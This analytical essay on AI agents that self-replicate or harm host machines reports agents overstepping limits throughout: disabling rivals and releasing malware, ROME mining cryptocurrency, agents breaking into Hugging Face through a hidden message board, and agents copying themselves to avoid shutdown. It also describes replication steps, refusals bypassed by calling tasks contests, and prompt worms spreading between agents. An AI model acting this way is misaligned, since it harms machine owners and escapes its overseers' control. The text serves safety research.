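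The agents got in each other's way and assumed the obstruction was deliberate. According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, some disabled their rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed their processes, and released self-replicating malware against them. Others realized that somebody had given them incompatible instructions. Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026) reports that these agents apologized, deleted their malicious code, agreed on a truce and asked for a human to decide. A few held tournaments and agreed that the losers would withdraw. Mythos 5, the newest of the three models tested, reached a truce in 98 percent of cases, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 tended to use force.

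Nobody had asked for malware, and translating a program into Go doesn't require any. Malware became useful once rivals were undoing the work, because self-copying code is hard to remove. This is a small example of the pattern that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. (The sabotage was intended harm, since the agents used it as a means.) But the agents were also mistaken about why their work kept disappearing, and the ones that found out the real reason generally stopped fighting. The difference between Mythos 5 and the older models also suggests that the tendency depends heavily on the model, which fits the critics' view that convergence is only a tendency.

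### What training rewards

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. For a programming task, the score typically depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The tests don't check what else the agent did on the machine.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on an Alibaba agent called ROME, reports that during training the agent diverted graphics processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection to an outside machine that could have given someone remote access. The prompts hadn't asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them. Engineers began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the training servers, which were probing the internal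 network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a break-in or a wrong setting, but the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several training runs. The training logs showed that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

The mining was a fairly pure case of parasitic harm, because it slowed the training and made it more expensive. It is much less clear why ROME did it. *Let It Flow* calls the behavior "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, a phrase that combines two ideas the previous section separated. If the mining was instrumental, it should have helped with something, and it's hard to see how a few coins would help an agent repair software. It must have had some other cause if it was a side effect.

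ROME may have learned to mine because mining was rewarded, but the paper doesn't give enough evidence to establish this. ROME's developers built on a method called REINFORCE, which strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed. An action that has no effect on the score will sometimes occur in a successful attempt and be strengthened by chance. Over many attempts these accidents tend to cancel out, so a useless habit should fluctuate rather than grow steadily. The paper doesn't show that attempts with mining scored higher than attempts without it, or report how often ROME mined or how much it earned. ROME may also have picked up the idea from its other training material, which included about a million public software projects and commands that people had posted on developer forums. The case is good evidence that an agent in training can take resources that nobody assigned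 to it for that purpose, but weak evidence about the cause.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is much better documented. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they ended up inside Hugging Face's systems.

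OpenAI's technical report traces the behavior to a training task that was unintentionally impossible. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. After spending a long time looking for a workaround, it tried to get online through a server that supplied agents with software packages. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent was missing a file and left a note on that server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own, and within weeks agents were using the server as a message board.

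By late June, agents in the security evaluation had taken control of the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' combined, sustained activity overloaded the server and made it unavailable. This outage is the part of the incident most like the Morris worm. No agent stood to gain from it, least of all those using the server to communicate.

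OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and were reaching the internet again. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in those systems and login credentials that people had accidentally left in public. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production machines, obtained some of its internal credentials and data, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

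METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the analysis does not cover the notes from May and June.

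The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were after. According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score, and damaging Hugging Face would not have helped them do so.

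Some people therefore read the incident as agents doing what their training had taught them to do. In July, Fortune (2026) described an AI that was "just completing a task" and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account and found that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. This reading has a lot of support. The evaluation consisted of finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI lists persistence among its lessons as a valuable trait that can make misalignment worse, along with reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the designers didn't want. It had also trained the internal model during the weeks when the first message board and a route to the internet existed, and agents running that model built the second board. That sequence fits a learned habit, though a comparison with the same model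 trained without the board would be stronger evidence.

But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be right, because "what they were trained to do" may mean what the training rewarded or what the trainers wanted. Those two also differed for the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. The agents tested other people's credentials, found that they worked and passed them on to other agents, so the further suggestion that they didn't know they were hacking is hard to believe. Like Morris, they got in deliberately, and the further harm was incidental to what they wanted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

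### Plain error

Some excess copying happens because the agent misreads the situation. Liu and colleagues describe a run of the termination test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted correctly at first. It set up a new group of three copies that the process shutting it down couldn't reach, and checked that they were running. It then saw that the old group was still shrinking, concluded that its fix had failed, and created another three copies under a different name. The old group was going to shrink regardless, so the agent could have repeated this mistake each time it checked.

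In another run, Qwen3-32B created a group of eight copies and soon afterward repeated the command. Liu and colleagues count this as excessive use of resources, although Kubernetes normally rejects a second group with the same name, so the second command may have had no effect. Zhang and colleagues also report cases where a model chose the wrong target. Qwen3-8B once copied the first service in alphabetical order instead of its own, and GPT-4o tried to scale up a service that didn't exist.

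Delay makes such errors worse. New copies take time to start and more time to show up in measurements of the load. An agent that checks too early sees no improvement and may order more copies. The worm at Xerox PARC kept adding copies based on similarly bad information. In one run with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B generated reasoning that the new copies might not be ready or the figures might be out of date, and chose to wait and watch. Zhang and colleagues think such checking explains why reasoning reduced overuse in the load test, from 70 to 50 percent of runs for Qwen3-8B and from 100 to 80 percent for Qwen3-32B. This is plausible, but each drop amounts to two runs out of ten.

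These errors need a different remedy from the other causes, because an accurate count will stop an agent that has merely lost track of its copies. An agent that is trying to make too many will use better information to do so. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that agents verify the state of the system and the target of a command before they act. They also mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies without limit on a user's own cluster, but give no source for it.

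### How often agents copied themselves

Only the Shanghai tests involved agents that copied themselves. For open-weight models, each new copy loaded the model's weights onto additional processors. For other models, each copy was a new instance of the agent software that called the same model on its developer's servers. The experimenters had given the agents permission to start copies on a cluster built for the purpose. The tests therefore measure agents' willingness to copy themselves but not their ability to do so on machines secured against it.

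In Anthropic's test, it was malware that replicated. ROME took processor time, but there is no sign that it tried to move its weights. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took credentials, code and control of other people's machines, but OpenAI itself had launched all 1,200 of them.

This pattern makes sense if agents mostly do what has helped them score well. Training tasks are usually short and scored on a result. Finding a missing file, getting a working password or looking at the scoring program can raise the score within the hour. Making a second copy of the agent seldom can, and it takes effort. If this explanation is right, copying should appear first in agents whose work rewards staying online or having many workers at once, such as agents that manage services. The Shanghai researchers found it in agents of this kind. The explanation is a conjecture that fits a handful of cases,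 and it covers only how copying begins. Once copies exist and differ from one another, natural selection could favor those that copy themselves more, whatever the reason for the first copy.

The Hugging Face agents also found a way to get help without copying themselves. An agent that lacked a file or access to a system could leave a note on the message board, where hundreds of other agents that OpenAI was already paying to run might read it and do part of the work.

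## How an AI system copies itself onto other machines

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. A weight-based replicator brings its own model and has to find somewhere else to run it. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz, lists the five steps into which Anthropic divided this process in October 2026. The model finds a machine on the network, gains the ability to run code there, sends over its weights and the software that runs them, gets the model running, and tries to repeat the process from the new machine.

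An AI system must first find a machine that is reachable, poorly protected and powerful enough to run its model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers with both weak security and suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models.

An AI agent can get control of another machine by exploiting a security flaw, using a password or getting the owner's permission. An agent with money could also rent a machine. An attempt to exploit a flaw fails if the owner has fixed it, or if breaking into one program doesn't give the agent control of the computer it runs on.

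The time it takes to send a model's weights to another machine depends mostly on their size and the speed of the connection. The largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy is about 119 gigabytes, or 952 gigabits. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. An agent can avoid sending the weights by having the new machine download an open-weight model from a public site. Some agents in the experiments did this without anyone suggesting it.

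To run the model, the agent has to install software that suits the new machine's processor and operating system, then start the model and the agent software around it. To make further copies, the new copy also needs instructions and the ability to carry them out. If a large model installs a smaller one because the large one won't fit, a weaker agent has to make the next copy.

An attempt succeeds only if every step does. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of finding a machine, getting control of it, sending the weights and starting the copy, each given that the earlier steps worked, then the chance of a new copy is

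*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If copying takes four steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole attempt has about a 41 percent chance. An AI system can spread even when this overall chance, *p*, is low, because a copy can often try again. If a copy makes *n* attempts before somebody removes it, it leaves *np* new copies on average, and the number of copies tends to grow if *np* is above 1. With a 10 percent success rate, growth would require more than ten attempts per copy. Most of the experiments measured something like *p*. They provide much less evidence about *n*, which depends on how quickly people notice and respond.

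### Testing the skills one at a time

Researchers tested parts of this cycle before any model could complete it. In 2023 Megan Kinniment and co-authors at METR introduced the idea of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists METR's replication tasks, which included getting into a cloud account, starting a server and installing GPT-J, an older open-weight model. An agent could pass them all without copying itself, because GPT-J wasn't the model running the agent.

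In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a larger collection of such tests. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the systems that store them, installing them on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. They tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

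According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. A model gets ten attempts at each task and passes if it succeeds once. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time passes with probability 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. A model that needed four skills in a row, each at 7 percent, would succeed only about once in 40,000 tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was surely better than that at many of the tasks, but separate scores are weak evidence that a model can complete the whole sequence, so someone had to test that directly.

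### Copying on request

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built 32 agents, each around a different open-weight model, and told each one to replicate itself as a new running instance. They left out models that run only on a company's servers, because a "copy" of one would stop working as soon as the company switched the original off. Each agent had ten attempts, and an attempt counted as a success if a second copy of the model and agent program was running on the target and responded to messages.

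Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as nine. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven of ten attempts. An agent built on Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

The prompt gave the agents an address and a passkey, which they exchanged for access to the target, so they didn't have to find a machine or break into one. The target was a container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer) with a powerful GPU, on the same physical server as the original. Each agent's files included a script for starting its model. Pan and colleagues made installation harder by leaving some necessary packages off the installation list, so the agents had to notice what was missing and install it.

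The result is solid within these limits. It was surprising at the time because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only a few of the subtasks involved in replication, and most of the Fudan models ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues suggest that the companies' tests underestimated what their models could do. That may be right, but the tasks weren't identical, and the companies hadn't published enough about their agent software for anyone to check.

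Pan and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.69 between a model's success rate at copying itself and its average score on LiveBench, a general benchmark of skills such as reasoning and programming. No model that scored below about 39 copied itself. Copying apparently takes no special training and comes with general competence at using a computer, so it would be hard for developers to remove the ability without making their agents worse at ordinary work.

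When they met obstacles, some of the agents killed other processes that were in the way or searched the system for anything that might help. This harms nobody in a test container, but on a real host the killed process could be doing the owner's work.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step of breaking into the other machine. Each target was a server running a web application with one security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain a password, take control of the server and set up a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. Agents running Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

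| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
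| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

In the runs behind the 81 percent figure, Claude Opus 4.6 put a different model on the new machines instead of copying itself, and that model succeeded in only 19 percent of its own attempts. A chain of copies that began with Opus 4.6 would therefore slow down after the first step. Among models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B had the highest success rate, at 33 percent. It did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, but the two ran in different agent software and the samples are small, so the difference may not mean much.

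Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy running in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, transferred the weights in 35 of 36 runs. Since Opus 4 already broke in every time, nearly all the visible improvement between the Claude models was in moving the weights and starting the copy. Improvement in breaking in would probably have been visible too if the targets had been harder.

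For Qwen3.5-122B, the largest single drop came after the break-in, when its agent was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying with an empty conversation record. Of the 47 runs without a refusal, 30 reached full control of the server, but the second agent started in only 15 of those. Air and colleagues blame most of the later failures on slow transfers and on agents running out of room for text. Better agent software might well fix problems like these without any change to the model.

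To keep spreading, a copy has to make another copy. Air and colleagues saved successful Qwen3.5-122B copies and started each new round from one of them. The success rate fell from 19 percent in the first round to 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of copies would complete all three rounds about one time in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001).

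In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented server in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next did the same to one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The servers had different flaws and different passwords. Air and colleagues stopped the experiment there, with the last copy ready to continue. They describe this as one completed run and give no success rate, so it shows that such a chain can happen but not that it is likely.

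The researchers acknowledge that they made the task easier. The prompt named the target, and every target had a simple flaw, no defensive software and a GPU large enough for the model. The application also contained the password for the whole server, which real applications rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, says that sending 100 gigabytes to each new host would be very noticeable on a company network.

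### A worm that borrows its victims' processors

An AI system that needs a large GPU on every host can copy itself to few machines. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a way around this limit at the University of Toronto. Their worm installs its model only on machines with a suitable GPU. On other machines, it installs just the agent software, which sends queries to a copy of the model on a GPU machine elsewhere. A camera or an old office computer can then serve as a base for further attacks even though it can't run the model.

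The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-center GPU. Guan and colleagues don't name it, to avoid helping anyone build a real worm, and they didn't retrain it. They think small models had done badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability. Their software therefore gave the model relevant information at each stage, recorded what the model had already tried, and made it abandon approaches that weren't working.

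Guan and colleagues ran 15 seven-day trials, each time releasing the worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mixture of Linux, Windows and smaller devices. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and put a running copy of its agent on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (They report that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent; 73.8 percent is 23.1 divided by 31.3.) The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

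The worm could look up published warnings, so it also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model had finished training. Fixing the few flaws the Morris worm used could stop it, but fixing one flaw wouldn't stop this worm if another remained on the same machine.

Individual agents often failed, but the worm spread as far as it did because its copies kept retrying difficult targets until one succeeded. In the earlier formula, *p* was low for many machines, but *n* was large, partly because nobody was trying to remove the worm.

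Before attacking a machine, a copy reserved it through a shared service so that no other copy would attack it at the same time. Copies also skipped machines that already had the worm, and passed requests to another GPU if one was overloaded. Morris's 1988 worm needed similar coordination. But this works only while the copies have correct information about each other, and the PARC worm went wrong because its copies did not. It also limits the number of agents on a machine but not how much work the GPU machines take on.

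The worm spread slowly. Guan and colleagues report that it took about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. That is roughly one new machine every seven hours, whereas the agents in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes per copy. However, the Toronto targets were more varied, and the agents had to find them themselves.

These conditions also favored the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw. The network had no internal barriers, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, and no software that would respond to an attack. At the start, the model ran on GPU machines outside the network, which represented victims from an earlier stage of the outbreak, so the worm didn't have to capture its first GPU unaided. However, Guan and colleagues gave the worm no means of hiding. A criminal would probably add some, so in that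 respect the tested worm was weaker than a real one might be.

### The floor and the ceiling

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman examined whether a replicator could operate without any data-center hardware. They looked at cheap connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, which are numerous and often poorly secured. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company tested the parts of such a replicator separately.

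In a test on unfamiliar hardware, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, set up inference on eight of nine kinds of machine, ranging from hobbyist boards and Apple computers to a Google data-center chip.

In a second test, Anthropic bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each. None had enough memory to hold Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, so the researchers divided it among them. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each box stored two layers, did its part of the calculation and passed the result on. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Each box holds layers that the others lack, so if one drops out, the group stops until something replaces it.

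The third test was the only one in which an agent spread. Anthropic built a network of eight simulated Android devices, each with an administration port that anyone could use without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on the devices. As in the Palisade tests with Claude, the agent copied a different model instead of itself.

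No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested completed the sequence on its own, although The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also could. The smaller models completed many of the individual steps but failed before the end. Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) describes a test in which a small model could consult Claude Opus 4.8 but did no better, because it could not work out which questions to send. Notes from earlier copies did help with setting up inference.

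Anthropic describes this as a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the smallest model that can carry out the whole cycle, and the ceiling is the largest model that fits in the memory of cheap devices. A replicator can run on those devices only if the floor is below the ceiling, and for now it isn't. GLM-5.2 is almost 30 times the size of the model that filled 15 TV boxes.

A larger group of machines can run a larger model, but more slowly and less reliably. As small models improve, the smallest model able to copy itself gets smaller. Anthropic projected that models of around 30 billion weights will be good enough by the end of 2026. It based this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Infobae, the researchers call the index a rough guide and expect a working replicator slightly later. Their caution is justified, because the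 small models failed at carrying out many steps in a row, and a general score may rise faster or slower than that skill.

Air and colleagues' results also suggest that the floor depends on the hosts and on the software around the model. In their tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, had completed the whole cycle three times in a row by May 2026. Its targets were ordinary GPU servers, the prompt gave their locations, and the software divided the job between two agents. The floor is already below the ceiling on GPU servers with planted flaws, but not on TV boxes. The Toronto worm suggests that a replicator might be able to spread on TV boxes anyway, since they could send their queries to a larger machine.

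Anthropic made the break-in trivial in its experiment, so its researchers accept that their result is an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The assumption is partly realistic, because some TV boxes leave the factory with the same port open as in the experiment, volny.centrum.cz reports. Infobae points out that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open-weight models look dangerous, which is a good reason to read its forecast carefully but doesn't affect the measurements.

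### How much computing two million TV boxes would provide

A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices that act together. One called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes, so Anthropic used it to estimate how much a replicator could gain from hosts of this kind. If it takes 15 boxes to run one copy of the Gemma model, then

2,000,000 / 15 ≈ 133,000 groups,

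and at 0.39 tokens a second for each group,

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second.

Anthropic estimates that such a fleet has the capacity of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 processors, which implies about 1,300 tokens a second per processor. A single company could rent 40 of these processors without anyone noticing.

The calculation assumes that every box is as good as the ones Anthropic bought, which Tom's Hardware says had four gigabytes of memory, a lot for a device this cheap. It also assumes that all two million boxes are switched on, belong to complete groups, and do nothing else. The most doubtful assumption is that their connections are as good as those between Anthropic's boxes, which were next to each other on a local network. Most hijacked boxes would be in different homes, and every token has to pass through all 15 boxes in a group. A real fleet would almost certainly produce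 fewer than 52,000 tokens a second, though a replicator that also captured some better hardware could produce more.

Each copy would also be slow, which the total doesn't show. A group produces one token about every 2.6 seconds, so a 500-word page would take around half an hour. Anthropic estimates that setting up inference on a new host would take the Gemma model 71 to 150 hours on this hardware. If it spent all that time producing text, it would write 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, presumably mostly commands, error messages and second attempts. The estimate for Qwen3.5-9B is 28 to 51 hours, whereas a conventional worm can infect a machine in seconds.

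An AI system that copies itself slowly can still spread quickly. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by agents, even at 28 hours each, but the copies would share that work. If every copy produced another one every 28 hours, and none failed or disappeared, a single copy would become two million after 21 doublings, in less than 25 days. No small model can do this today, and owners unplug their machines. Even so, the time each copy takes limits the spread less than failed attempts and lost hosts do.

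A replicator could move faster by sending more data, but that would make it easier to find. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic sees this as an advantage for defenders, since it is unusual for a TV box to receive files of several gigabytes. Constant traffic between the boxes in a group is also unusual.

### People set the goal

In all four sets of experiments, people told the agents to spread or built software for that purpose. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries), and say that they measured only capability. The chance that an agent spreads is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A success rate of 33 percent estimates only the chance of success, so an agent with that rate could still be very unlikely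 to spread if it rarely or never tries.

There is some evidence on how often AI systems try to copy themselves without being told to, and most of it is reassuring. According to Air and colleagues, success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but no model spontaneously tried to copy itself. However, Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and, without being told to replicate, copied itself elsewhere to keep pursuing a long-term goal. The researchers had designed the situation to see whether this would happen, and a long-term goal makes copying useful for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave. These cases show that an explicit order isn't always necessary, but they are poor evidence of how often a system would copy itself in normal use.

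Some models also refused to take part, often because they judged the break-in to be unauthorized access. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 327 of 421 against the third. Air and colleagues left these runs out of their success rates, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. They found that describing the task as a security contest or a safety test could get around a refusal. An agent that began spreading on its own initiative would have no one to describe the task that way, though it might produce an equally effective justification itself.

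The experiments also don't show whether unprompted copying would continue. In the chain from Canada to India, each agent passed on the original prompt, so every copy began with the same order to spread. An agent that copied itself only because it needed more processors for a calculation would probably give the copy part of that calculation, and the copy might finish its part and stop. Copying would continue only if each generation had its own reason to copy itself or inherited one in its instructions.

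None of the experiments measured the burden on the host machines either. The machines were virtual, rented or bought for the experiments, and nobody was trying to work on them. Guan and colleagues counted how many machines their worm reached in a week, but those machines had no users to notice how slow they had become.

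## Prompts and personas that spread through agents and people

The agents in the copying experiments needed machines that could run a model. A replicator made only of text doesn't need to bring a model with it, because companies and private users already run models that read text from strangers and act on it. The text is also much smaller than a model. The files that distinguish one agent from another can total about 50 kilobytes, and the largest model that Palisade's agents copied is more than two million times that size.

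A text-based replicator needs a model that acts on it and a channel from that model's output to the next model's input, such as email, a group chat, a shared file or a person who copies and pastes. Language models may act on a replicator because they receive their owner's instructions and the emails or web pages they are reading as one stretch of text, and they can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

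Prompts and personas that spread as text are small, but they depend on whoever runs the model. A provider can train the model to ignore the text, block requests that contain it, or withdraw the model. The Toronto worm, by contrast, had its own local model. Guan and colleagues point out that it therefore did not rely on an outside service that someone could monitor or disable.

### Prompts that pass from agent to agent

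*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an early example, Morris II, a worm that spreads through email assistants and is named after the Morris worm of 1988. These assistants store incoming mail and look up relevant old messages when they draft a reply. An infected message contains text that leads the model to repeat the same text in its reply. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle starts again when that assistant looks it up, without anyone having to click on anything. Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that handles images as well as text.

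In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a doctored image instead of text. An agent that retrieves the image from its memory behaves harmfully and passes the image to its chat partner, which stores it too. They call this an infectious jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety training. They simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. Each agent has one partner per round, so the number of infected agents can at most double each round, and it takes at least 20 rounds to go from one infected agent to a million. According to ZDNET's *As AI agents spread, so do the risks, scholars say*, the image reached nearly all the agents after 27 to 31 rounds. Attacking each pair separately would have reached an eighth of them in 32 rounds.

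The simulation made it easy for the image to spread. Every agent ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an image that worked on one worked on all, and random pairing spread it throughout the population. Gu and colleagues also showed that the infection dies out if agents recover fast enough relative to how fast they infect others, but had no practical way to achieve this.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal-agent system with more than 40,000 active instances. At the start of every session, an OpenClaw agent loads text files that hold its instructions, personality and memory, and it can edit those files. The worm is a passage of text that gets into the startup instructions, makes the agent run a command on its owner's machine and spreads to other agents in the same chat. One version of the command only used up processor time and paid tokens.

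In 2,250 trials on an isolated testbed, the worm completed the whole cycle 63 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 40 percent for agents running Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for those running Minimax-M2.5. In 90 further tests, each with five restarts, no agent removed the text by itself. Some agents refused to run the command but still passed the text on, so an owner could have an infected agent without noticing.

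Text spread less reliably when agents passed it on in their own words. As they rephrased it, an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and these chains averaged 3.0 of a possible five steps. The contents of web links and add-on packages stayed the same, and chains that passed them on averaged 4.1 steps for links and 4.8 for packages.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated how far the worm could get among all OpenClaw agents. Suppose each infected agent meets *k* others per cycle and infects each with probability *s*, while owners clean up a share γ of the infections. In their model the infected share settles at

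1 + ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 + *ks*).

With *k* = 5, *s* = 0.4 and γ = 0.05, this is about 95 percent, even though 0.4 is the rate for the most resistant model. If owners cleaned up half of all infections every cycle, it would still be 37 percent. The value of *s* comes from the experiments, but the five contacts and the cleanup rates are assumptions. The formula also assumes that any agent can meet any other, whereas most personal agents probably deal with the same few contacts repeatedly. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent's commands from the rest of the machine, stopped the worm completely. But the controls that would break the cycle were not enabled in any of the public configurations the researchers examined.

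A mixture of agents can also sustain a prompt that would die out among agents of one kind. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through such a case. To take simpler, invented numbers, suppose an infected email assistant infects on average 0.5 other email assistants and 1.5 coding agents, and an infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.2 email assistants. Among either kind alone, each generation would be half the size of the last. Together, they give a growth factor per generation of

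0.5 + √(1.5 × 0.2) ≈ 1.05,

so the prompt spreads. Blocking it in just one direction between the two kinds brings the factor back to 0.5. In Matsuoka's own example, isolating agents and stopping the text from persisting reduce the factor from 1.092 to 0.381.

Researchers have since built worms that cross between different agent programs. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that uses files the programs load automatically. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents in which prompts served as malware, includes three worms. One, AgentHopper, was a demonstration that spread among coding assistants through shared code repositories. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to August 2026, warns against treating a controlled worm as evidence of uncontrolled spread on the public internet.

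All of these texts had an author who wanted them to spread, and any damage from their commands is intended. As with the 1988 worm, the copying itself might still do harm that the author didn't want, here by running up other people's inference bills. The closest thing to a prompt that spread without an author is the note-leaving among OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack, though the agents spread a habit rather than a fixed text.

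### Agents that copy their own files

An agent that can use a server can start a new agent with the same files, without having to persuade an existing agent to adopt its text. *Personality Self-Replicators*, by the LessWrong forum writer eggsyntax (2026), gives a harmless example. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a cloud service. While she sleeps, it uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw from its public repository, copies over its personality files and starts the program. Two agents with the same character are now running. Both send their requests to a model that some company operates, and neither has accessed a model's weights.

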